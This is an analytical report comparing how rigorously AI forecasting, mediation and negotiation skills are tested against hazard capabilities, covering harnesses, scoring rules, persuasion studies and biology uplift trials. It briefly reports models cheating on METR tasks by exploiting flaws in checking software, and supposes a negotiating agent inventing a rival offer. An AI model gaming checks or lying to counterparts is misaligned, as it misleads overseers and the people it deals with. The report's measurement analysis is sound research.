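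These scores would cover only part of what makes a good negotiation. Suppose a buyer's agent may pay up to £500 and a seller's agent may accept anything from £400. Any price in that range makes the two sides £100 better off between them, and the price decides the split. The buyer's agent is right to hide its £500 limit, but if both agents bluff too hard, they may walk away and lose the £100. A mediator's job is mostly to prevent that loss. The Arena would measure the loss only if ARIA scored the joint outcome of a challenge as well as each agent's own task. The request for proposals does not commit ARIA to doing so, and it doesn't mention a human baseline.

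ARIA has also shifted the programme towards security. The second version of the *Scaling Trust programme thesis* dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar and added "Foundations of Generative Security". Game theory would have been the natural area for studying when rivals can reach a stable agreement, though the programme still funds tools for negotiation.

The Arena has not opened. ARIA first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026, then in October, and now in early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. By 1 December, ARIA had chosen three partners and published an initial specification. The plan has become more ambitious, and agents will now run organisations in a physical space in the UK, where they will trade, operate machines and sell real products.

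### The British persuasion experiments

UK AISI has tested persuasion more carefully than any public body appears to have tested mediation. The largest study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), was first released as a preprint in June. It included four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the institute, which also supported the project.

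In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers prompted the AI to rely on information, the strategy that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found most effective. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 to all the human persuaders except the random members of the public.

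| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Sixteen hours of research and a tool to study the AI | 4.1 |
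| Coached debaters against a slowed-down AI | As above | 0.0 |

The last row helps explain the others. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

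In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. A related paper by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), reports that AI conversations also led people to sign real petitions.

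When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on a new donation decision.

### From persuading to mediating

Some of this skill would help a mediator, who has to understand what people mean from a few typed lines, find the facts that bear on each person's worries and keep them in the conversation. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Mediators also change minds to some extent. Groups that used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine ended up less divided, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) takes as a sign that some people's beliefs had changed.

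The AI's main advantage in persuasion probably carries over much less to mediation. It outperformed people by making more claims in less time, but a mediator who did the same would take up both sides' time. If many of the claims were false, the losing side would eventually find out and stop trusting the mediator. A mediator also works with two parties without knowing in advance what they will agree to, whereas a persuader has one listener and a fixed goal. An agreement is worth little if it depends on a mood that fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

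A persuasion test counts only one side's goal, so a study of mediation needs other measures, such as the two sides' combined points. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI mediators, human mediators and no mediator. After a message from the AI, the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, about a third of a standard deviation. It did not fall significantly in the other two groups. The AI also raised combined points in disputes where the two sides could trade, as when a seller mostly wants a bad review withdrawn and the buyer mostly wants a refund.

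UK AISI could still run a mediation test with much of what it already has. It can match strangers for live conversations, recruit and pay experts, and contact people again months later. It would also need to put two people who disagree in the same conversation and ask both whether they accept the outcome. But its mandate focuses on risk, which gives it more reason to study persuasion than mediation.

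### NIST's evaluation platform

In July 2026 NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that could in principle test almost any skill. Anyone may offer a private dataset with a task attached, and developers may submit models to be scored on it. The platform began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety. All three tests involve analysing images or video, and none concerns a coordination skill.

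NIST intends to add language tasks and eventually to offer hundreds of tests. A university could submit transcripts of settled disputes and ask models to find terms that both parties would have accepted. But NIST (2026) says it will choose early datasets partly by how easy they are to include, and a task that needs human judges is harder to add than one with an answer key. To test forecasting, the platform would have to accept questions about future events and score the answers later.

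### Why the exceptions do not amount to a standing test

| Programme | What was tested | Main aim | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (IARPA) | People's forecasts | Accuracy | Ended in 2015 |
| HFC (IARPA) | Forecasts by people and statistical models | Accuracy | Ended in 2020 |
| SHADE (DARPA) | Agents in Diplomacy | Collaboration and deception | Support order ran to 2024 |
| DASH (US Air Force) | AI and human battle plans | Advantage over an opponent | Third experiment in 2025 |
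| Scaling Trust (ARIA) | Agents that bargain and trade | Useful and secure agents | Arena due in early 2027 |
| Persuasion studies (UK AISI) | AI and human persuaders | Understanding a risk | Several studies, no fixed schedule |
| AI Technology Evaluation (NIST) | Image and video analysis | General measurement | Open to new tests |

IARPA's work is the strongest evidence against the claim of an imbalance, because the agency valued accurate forecasts for their own sake and spent years measuring them properly. But it did so before language models could compete, so its successes don't show how well a model released this autumn forecasts. The military programmes tested machines, but they mostly rewarded outwitting an enemy. UK AISI's persuasion studies use recent models and excellent human baselines, but persuasion overlaps only partly with mediation.

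Governments have paid for good tests of forecasting and for some tests of negotiation and planning. But none of the public programmes described here scores each new generation of leading models on forecasting, mediation or strategic judgement, as UK AISI does for cyber and biology. Lack of know-how doesn't explain this gap well, at least for forecasting, because IARPA worked out most of the method more than a decade ago. ARIA's Arena could become a partial exception in 2027 if it opens on time, takes its quarterly snapshots as planned and counts what both sides gain from a deal.

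## Experiments on how testing effort changes results

Governments have no standing tests of coordination skills, so comparing these skills with hazard capabilities means comparing independent tests with official ones. The comparison is fair only if a tester's effort has little effect on the score. Researchers have checked this by keeping the model or the questions the same and changing the harness, the computing budget, the scoring rule or the type of test. Each of these changes can alter the result substantially.

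### Harness and computing budget

UK AISI measured the effect of the harness on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems. It compared leading models in a very basic harness with leading models in the best harness outside developers had built by the same date. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. If that is a relative increase, a model that solved 40% of the problems in the basic harness would solve about 56% in the better one.

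Historically, the newest model in a basic harness performed worse than the previous generation's best combination of model and harness. This gap has recently begun to close, though UK AISI does not know why. Harnesses may matter less for newer models, the benchmark may have become too easy, or developers may need more time to build harnesses that suit the latest models.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported a very large harness effect in September 2026. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, while the higher score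 shows what Astra can do with its developer's help.

A good harness also reduces the computing needed to reach a given score. On one set of cyber tasks, UK AISI's best harness reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) that an unoptimised harness needed. Two testers who give a model the same computing budget can therefore report different scores if they use different harnesses.

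Results also depend on the token budget. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates cyber time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of these tasks, even with the limit. Without the limit, success rates would be too high for the institute to calculate a reliable horizon.

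Even these hazard scores may be too low. UK AISI acknowledges that it often cannot train models further, does not give them as much compute as they could use, and does not always build a special harness. But hazard testers often receive models with reduced safeguards, so refusals are less likely to lower the scores.

### The scoring rule

METR, a non-profit that tracks time horizons on software tasks, published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ only in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, which a model might do by exploiting a flaw in the checking software instead of solving the task. The horizon is shortest when those attempts count as failures and longest when they count as successes.

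Time horizons are especially sensitive to such choices because a model's success rate may fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 60% of ten-hour tasks, 50% of 32-hour tasks and 40% of 100-hour tasks. Its horizon at a 50% success rate is 32 hours. If a stricter rule lowers each success rate by ten percentage points, the horizon drops to ten hours, and if a more lenient rule raises each by ten points, it rises to 100. A modest disagreement about what counts as success therefore changes the horizon about threefold. METR also considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two longer figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are weak evidence of what the model can do, though they are still good evidence of how much the rule matters.

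Tests of negotiation require similar decisions. If an agent gets a lower price by inventing a rival offer, a tester could count the deal as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. Someone studying fraud would count it as a success, because a criminal would not mind the lie. A foreign ministry would probably count it as a failure, since the other side might discover the lie and stop talking. Two testers could therefore publish very different scores for the same skill, based on the same negotiations.

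### Writing a protocol and doing the work

The clearest evidence that the type of test matters comes from biology, where UK AISI's study of written protocols and the laboratory trial mentioned in the first section had very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran.

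| | UK AISI's protocol study | Active Site's laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People with no scientific background | 153 people with minimal laboratory experience |
| Task | Write instructions for recovering a virus | Grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a stand-in virus |
| AI group | Frontier models | Frontier models from three companies, plus the internet |
| Comparison group | Internet alone | Internet alone |
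| What counted as success | A feasible protocol | Completing all three core tasks |
| Result | Odds of success 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without |

UK AISI rates protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. It also had some protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the ratings made sense, but the outcome for each participant was still a document.

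Active Site's participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave all of them four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants received no protocol and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant chemicals. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers, so those filters do not explain the result. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

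Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished the core sequence. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. In a separate survey, biology experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

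Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 included 1, which would mean no effect.

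### Why the two biology results are compatible

The studies measured different stages of the same kind of work. In the first section's example, 54 of 100 people wrote a feasible protocol with AI and 20 of 100 without it. If only one in ten of them could then carry it out, about five in 100 would finish with AI and two in 100 without. In groups the size of Active Site's, that would be about four people with AI and one or two without, a difference that a trial this small could easily miss.

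Small numbers probably don't fully explain the result, since the internet group did slightly better. That group had up to 156 hours to search for published instructions and watch demonstrations, so it may have caught up on knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The trial's interval also makes it unlikely that AI raised the rate of finished laboratory work as much as it raised the odds of writing a feasible protocol, but it is consistent with a smaller benefit.

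The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report a new analysis by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. One step required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which takes no laboratory skill. The original study had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the correct pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. In their last recorded attempts, only 33 used the correct pieces, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method.

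Twelve people completed this task, a success rate for the hands-on work of 21% out of the original 56, or 41% out of 29. The new count makes manual skill look like a smaller obstacle and the models' mistakes look like a larger one, so a scoring rule can change the conclusion drawn from even a careful human trial. The higher figure may overstate the participants' manual skill, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work.

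Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so repeating the trial could show a larger benefit. Although the original result is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, it is poor evidence about anyone using a current one.

Practice with the models might also matter. UK AISI says its internal laboratory studies found that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship in the cell culture task. In their AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Neither finding shows whether more use causes more success, since people who are doing well may ask different questions from people who are stuck.

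Long cyber tests show a similar gap between performance on individual tasks and on a complete attack. Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on UK AISI's longest individual tasks, but Help Net Security reports that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Errors accumulate over long sequences, so a model with a 98% chance of completing each step has a 52% chance of completing all 32 if the steps are independent (0.98^32). A model that drafts good individual compromises could likewise fail at a weeks-long mediation.

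### The effect of elicitation on forecasting

A tester could measure how much elicitation improves forecasting by running the same model on the same questions twice, once with a plain prompt and once inside a purpose-built system. Public tournaments come close to this. On Metaculus, the best bot with the short fixed prompt fell from first place in early 2025 to 18th in spring 2026, so purpose-built systems evidently had an advantage by then. In software, by contrast, basic harnesses have recently been catching up.

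But the ranking does not show how far ahead the 17 bots were, and some of them were probably lucky. Their developers could also choose different models or combine several, so the ranking mixes the effects of the harness and the models inside it. The improvement since 2025 may partly reflect stronger entrants. There is good evidence that elicitation matters for forecasting, but these results do not provide a figure comparable with UK AISI's 40% for software.

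A harness can improve a model's Brier score without making the model more knowledgeable, by averaging its forecasts. Suppose a model answers the same question twice and gives probabilities of 60% and 90%. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 0.16 and 0.01, for an average of 0.085, while their mean, 75%, scores 0.0625. If the event does not happen, the two forecasts' scores average 0.585, while the mean forecast scores 0.5625. Averaging the forecasts improves the score by 0.0225 in both cases. The gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, so it is zero if the model gives the same answer every time.

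For comparison, the best model trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.02 in October 2025. One model's forecasts will often be closer together than 60% and 90%, which makes the gain from averaging smaller. Still, a tester who asks once and one who averages several answers could disagree about whether a model has reached the human baseline. Even the fixed-prompt bots on Metaculus combine five forecasts each, so they don't measure how well a model does with a single answer.

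A proper experiment would be fairly easy to run. If the difference between the plain and purpose-built scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, about 200 independent questions would give a tester an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.02 ((2.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02)² = 196). Metaculus scored 297 questions in the spring season alone. Running the experiment on both an older and a newer model would also show whether the advantage of purpose-built systems is growing or shrinking.

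The set-up also matters when testing skills that involve dealing with people. In the British persuasion study, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. Anyone testing mediation would have to decide whether to impose the same limits. How an AI compares with a human mediator may depend on whether the rules let it send both sides a long, detailed proposal within seconds.

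### Guidance for uplift studies

A study of how much AI helps people needs more than the model's own score. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI, as Pozniak and Sania propose for diplomatic work. They define uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. If 30% of people succeed with AI and 10% succeed without it, the uplift is 3. To test whether people with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone, they instead divide the performance of people with AI by the better of the other two results.

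Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions, show why testers should also test the AI alone. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without a human. This suggests that the novices obtained only about half of what a model could provide (28 ÷ 55 = 0.51), though they may have used different models. A tester who compared only novices and experts would conclude that AI had lifted novices above experts, but would miss this shortfall.

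Vaccaro and colleagues also advise testers to report or vary the conditions that could increase the effect, such as users' training, the harness, the computing budget and the chance to practise. Since missing a serious danger is worse than raising a false alarm, they want studies of harmful uplift to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter. A ministry choosing a negotiation tool would usually worry more about wrongly concluding that the tool helps.

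Vaccaro and colleagues note that researchers have used controlled experiments on people and AI almost entirely for benign tasks, such as writing and medical decisions. The basic methods were not invented for hazards, and a study of diplomats could borrow them. It might give some teams a model while they prepare for a practice negotiation, give other teams only their usual resources, and have the model prepare alone.

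METR (2026) published reflections on the laboratory trial by one of its researchers, who reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since the cost was within the range of leading biology benchmarks, one of which cost $2.9 million. The researcher proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues instead suggest predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, but this would also require earlier trials to establish how the two are related.

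Governments already commission trials of this size for hazards. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one on cyber-attacks, paid for by UK AISI, in which 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial focused on people below expert level. A model's score when working alone would be a poor guide to what such people could do with its help.

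American guidance has begun to cover both kinds of test. An earlier draft from the US testing centre covers automated benchmarks and describes them as best suited to structured tasks with answers that testers can verify. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reports that the draft describes them as less effective for subjective tasks or tasks that involve people. Mediation is subjective and involves people, so a tester who followed that advice would need a different method.

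The centre's draft on uplift studies, which NIST released on 24 November 2026 as SP 2400-801, could supply one. Its title refers to "SI-Driven Uplift" without limiting the subject to harmful uses. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February, so diplomats and mediators can still propose examples from their own work, such as a trial that measures whether a model helps two sides reach a lasting agreement.

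## Whether unequal testing misleads people about which capabilities lead

Unequal testing can mislead people even if every published score is correct. Suppose a model reaches the same level at two skills on the same day, but testers examine the first often with a good harness and the second rarely with a plain prompt. The public may learn about the first skill within weeks and the second a year later. Anyone who assumes that a skill appeared when its result was published will conclude that the first arrived earlier.

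### A model of detection lag

Most of the detection lag comes from two delays. One is the wait for the next test. A model can reach a given level at any point between two tests, so the wait averages half the interval. The other comes from weak elicitation. If testers get a score ten points below what a model can do, they will not see the level until models have improved by another ten points. In months:

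Average lag = (interval between tests ÷ 2) + 12 × (shortfall ÷ points gained per year)

In an invented example, skills A and B are equal, and both improve by 20 points a year. Testers examine A every month with full elicitation, and B once a year with elicitation that falls ten points short. A's test results lag its true level by an average of 0.5 months. B's lag by an average of 12 months, six from waiting for the test and six from the shortfall (12 × 10 ÷ 20). A therefore seems to lead by an average of 11.5 months, or about 19 points. The apparent lead can be anywhere from five to 18 months, depending on how soon the yearly test follows the improvement.

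The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Lag for A (months) | Lag for B (months) | A's apparent lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Both skills improve by only 10 points a year | 0.5 | 18 | 17.5 |
| Both skills improve by 40 points a year | 0.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Testers fully elicit B | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Testers fully elicit B and test it every quarter | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
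| Testers treat both skills alike | Equal | Equal | 0 |
| Testers withhold A's results for 11.5 months | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Unequal testing can also hide a real lead. If B had arrived 11.5 months before A, the two would seem to arrive together.

A steady shortfall distorts a skill's measured level but not its measured rate of progress. Someone who compared only the slopes of the two series would see a gain of 20 points a year in both and correctly conclude that the skills were improving equally fast.

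Testers can also correct some of the misleading impression later by running a new test on old models, which shows roughly when a skill first appeared. This works less well for forecasting, because old models know less about current events. Metaculus cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years as their training data aged.

Frequent testing matters more if AI improves quickly. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

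### Lags for the three coordination skills

Independent forecasting tests are much faster than the invented yearly test. ForecastBench accepts new forecasts every two weeks, so a new system waits a week on average to enter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it then typically takes about ten days to appear on the preliminary leaderboard and 50 days to appear on the main one. An early result therefore takes about two and a half weeks in total, and a fuller one takes about eight weeks.

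Weak elicitation would add far more delay. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with purpose-built harnesses beat the plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so a good harness is worth around nine months of progress, with a range of about six to 12 months (5 ÷ 0.9 and 11 ÷ 0.9). An institute that tested forecasting only with a plain prompt could detect a given level of skill most of a year late, even if it tested every fortnight. The estimate may be too high, because the five best bots in any tournament probably owe some of their lead to luck.

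The model gives no useful number for mediation and strategic judgement, because it relies on halving the interval between tests and none of the tests described earlier runs on a regular schedule.

A reader can reasonably take the lack of good results as a sign that models are bad at these skills only if good results would probably have come out by now if models were good at them. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that models can mediate at a professional level. If they can, she puts the chance that someone would have published a convincing test by now at 60%. If they cannot, she puts the chance that someone would have published a wrongly favourable one at 10%. Seeing no favourable result should lower her estimate from 50% to 31% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9)). But if hardly anyone is testing for this skill, and the two chances are 10% and 2%, her estimate should fall only to 48%.

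### Biases in the other direction

Some practices make hazard capabilities look less advanced than they are, or coordination skills more so.

Governments may publish hazard results late. UK AISI began testing in November 2023 and published its first analysis of trends in December 2025. According to that analysis, a model first beat biology PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024. Anyone who relied on the report alone learned of this almost two years late, a longer delay than the 12 months for skill B. The American centre's decision in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments could have a similar effect. Hazard testers also fall short in eliciting what models can do.

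Developers of helpful tools, by contrast, have reasons to publish their best results. In another invented case, a company measures its negotiation tool five times, with a random error that has a standard deviation of five points, and publishes only the best score. The best of five such scores is on average 5.8 points too high (1.16 × 5). If the tool improves by 20 points a year, it will seem to reach a given level about three and a half months early.

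Forecasting has had several early claims of this kind. AIA Forecaster, one of the systems Metaculus reviewed, scored 0.108 on two sets of ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. The outcomes were already known when it ran, and its developers found that a small share of its search results leaked information. They also tested it on 64 live questions, but compared it with market prices rather than superforecasters. The claim may have been roughly right, but the evidence for it came later.

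Tests of coordination skills can also be too easy. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Good Judgment points out that by mid-April only one still did. Developers now know which published statistics the organisers use for that leaderboard's questions.

Dominus compared how ForecastBench's own simple models scored on market questions with and without the market price in the prompt. They scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than an uninformed guess, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. A model with almost no forecasting skill of its own can therefore score in the high 60s.

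For forecasting, these upward biases may now outweigh the detection lag, which is only about two months for promptly entered systems. The 2024 human baseline may also be too low, so the July 2026 announcement of parity could have been premature. For mediation, the long gaps between tests probably matter more, although the best-known experiment also favoured the AI because its human mediators were amateurs.

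### Scores without a common unit

Even if the skills were tested promptly and with equal effort, the results would not directly show which skill leads, because task length, Brier scores and the share of participants persuaded have no common unit.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay that takes up an argument by Lizka Vaintrob, explains why it is hard to measure AI capabilities on a scale with equal intervals. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees on a thermometer is the same increase as a rise from 20 to 30, but equal rises in a benchmark score may not reflect equal gains in ability. If many of the questions are about equally difficult, a small gain in ability near that level will raise the score a lot. The test will usually still rank two models correctly, but the gap between their scores is not a reliable measure of how much they differ in ability.

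The choice of scale can change how much progress there seems to be, even within one skill. In October 2025 the best model's Brier score on ForecastBench was about 25% worse than the superforecasters' (0.101 against 0.081). On ForecastBench's current index, which Dominus gives as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, those scores become 68.2 and 71.5, a gap of just over three points. Both comparisons are correct, but the model looks much closer to the superforecasters on the index.

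An index can also change without any change in skill. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes the fall to the conversion, which depends on how hard the whole pool of questions has been.

Dates are a more promising common unit, since testers can record when models first matched a stated group of people at each skill. Models beat biology PhDs on UK AISI's questions in early 2024 and matched superforecasters in about July 2026, which suggests that biology leads by about two and a half years. But superforecasters are a more select group than biologists with PhDs. AI did well much sooner against ordinary forecasters. According to Metaculus, the public's median forecast fell from second on ForecastBench in about 2024 to 22nd by October 2025. A fair comparison would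 need groups with similar standing in their fields, such as qualified biologists and working intelligence analysts.

### General ability as a substitute for tests

The best argument that unequal testing does little harm is that officials could infer a model's coordination skills from the tests they already have if one general ability determines how well it does at almost everything. A good deal of evidence supports this argument.

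The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores captures about half of the variation among models, and that every benchmark contributes to it positively. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both tests rank models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation is almost as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for those from the same field (0.79).

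Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so two tests can rank models similarly even if they measure unrelated abilities. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

The correlations also have two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation. After it removed the general component from the scores, the next pattern set apart Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out tasks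 with software and relatively weak at images and advanced mathematics.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses the meaning of general intelligence from psychology, which is that abilities are correlated. A person or model can therefore have many abilities without having general intelligence. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tests whether four kinds of skill describe models better than a single kind does, partly because some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI.

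If the contingent explanation is right, an untested skill might actually be behind, because developers tend to work on what they measure. UK AISI found that models' scores on a general science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks on their safeguards. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort developers put into them. A skill such as mediation is different from a safeguard, but it might also need dedicated effort.

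The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Epoch AI can estimate the difficulty only after some models have taken the benchmark. For an untested skill, the index could at most predict which model is best. It could not predict whether that model is good enough to help with a ceasefire, or whether models reached a professional standard in mediation before biology. An institute could therefore use general ability to run fewer tests, estimating the other models' scores from the results of a few, but someone would still have to test those few.

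Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber do not solve this problem. Epoch AI scales every field to the same overall level, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The indexes can therefore show that one model is unusually good at cyber for its general ability, but not that AI as a whole is further ahead in cyber than in mathematics.

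### How closely forecasting follows general ability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* presents forecasting as a useful proxy for general intelligence because it requires gathering data, reasoning about causes and handling probabilities. The rankings partly support this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the ECI and accuracy on ForecastBench across 23 models. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.86.

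Lee and colleagues also built a forecasting test from the strategy game Freeciv. They gave each model a written report on a game at turn 60, asked 4,655 yes-or-no questions about later turns, and then let the game continue. Models read the reports almost perfectly, so most of their errors came from forecasting. Across 31 models, the correlation between forecasting scores and the ECI was 0.48 overall, but it fell from 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.29 for events 150 turns ahead.

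These correlations are high enough to be useful but too low to replace a test. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model with the higher ECI is the better forecaster in about 75% of pairs at a correlation of 0.68, and in about 67% at 0.48.

For one important type of question, the relationship reverses. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast numbers that grow faster and faster and may suddenly stop doing so. In one experiment, they simulated 50 epidemics. Each model saw 60 days of rising infections, without being told what the numbers represented, and gave a range of values for later dates. The simulation then introduced public health measures, and infections fell.

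More capable models did worse (a correlation of −0.62 across 27 models). They recognised the exponential growth and extended it further, so the top of their range was far above the real figure. When the researchers used steady growth with the same kind of sudden drop, more capable models did better (0.61), so the drop alone did not cause the worse results.

The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis and episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues had chosen those cases because the trend broke, which could exaggerate the problem, so they also used 1,339 measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, without selecting for severity. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

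These experiments mostly gave models unlabelled numbers and little time to reason, whereas an official would normally say that the numbers were COVID-19 cases. Naming the country and start date reversed the COVID-19 result, from −0.49 to 0.39, but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one response about Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise prices, then gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

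The scoring rule also matters. When Merrill and colleagues scored yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, more capable models did better, even on long-range forecasts. They did worse only when the score counted the whole predicted range, including how far the highest values were from the outcome. ForecastBench currently uses yes-or-no questions, so it could miss the problem, although the institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026. A health minister needs an accurate upper estimate of how bad an epidemic could get, and a higher ECI may be a misleading guide to which model will provide one.

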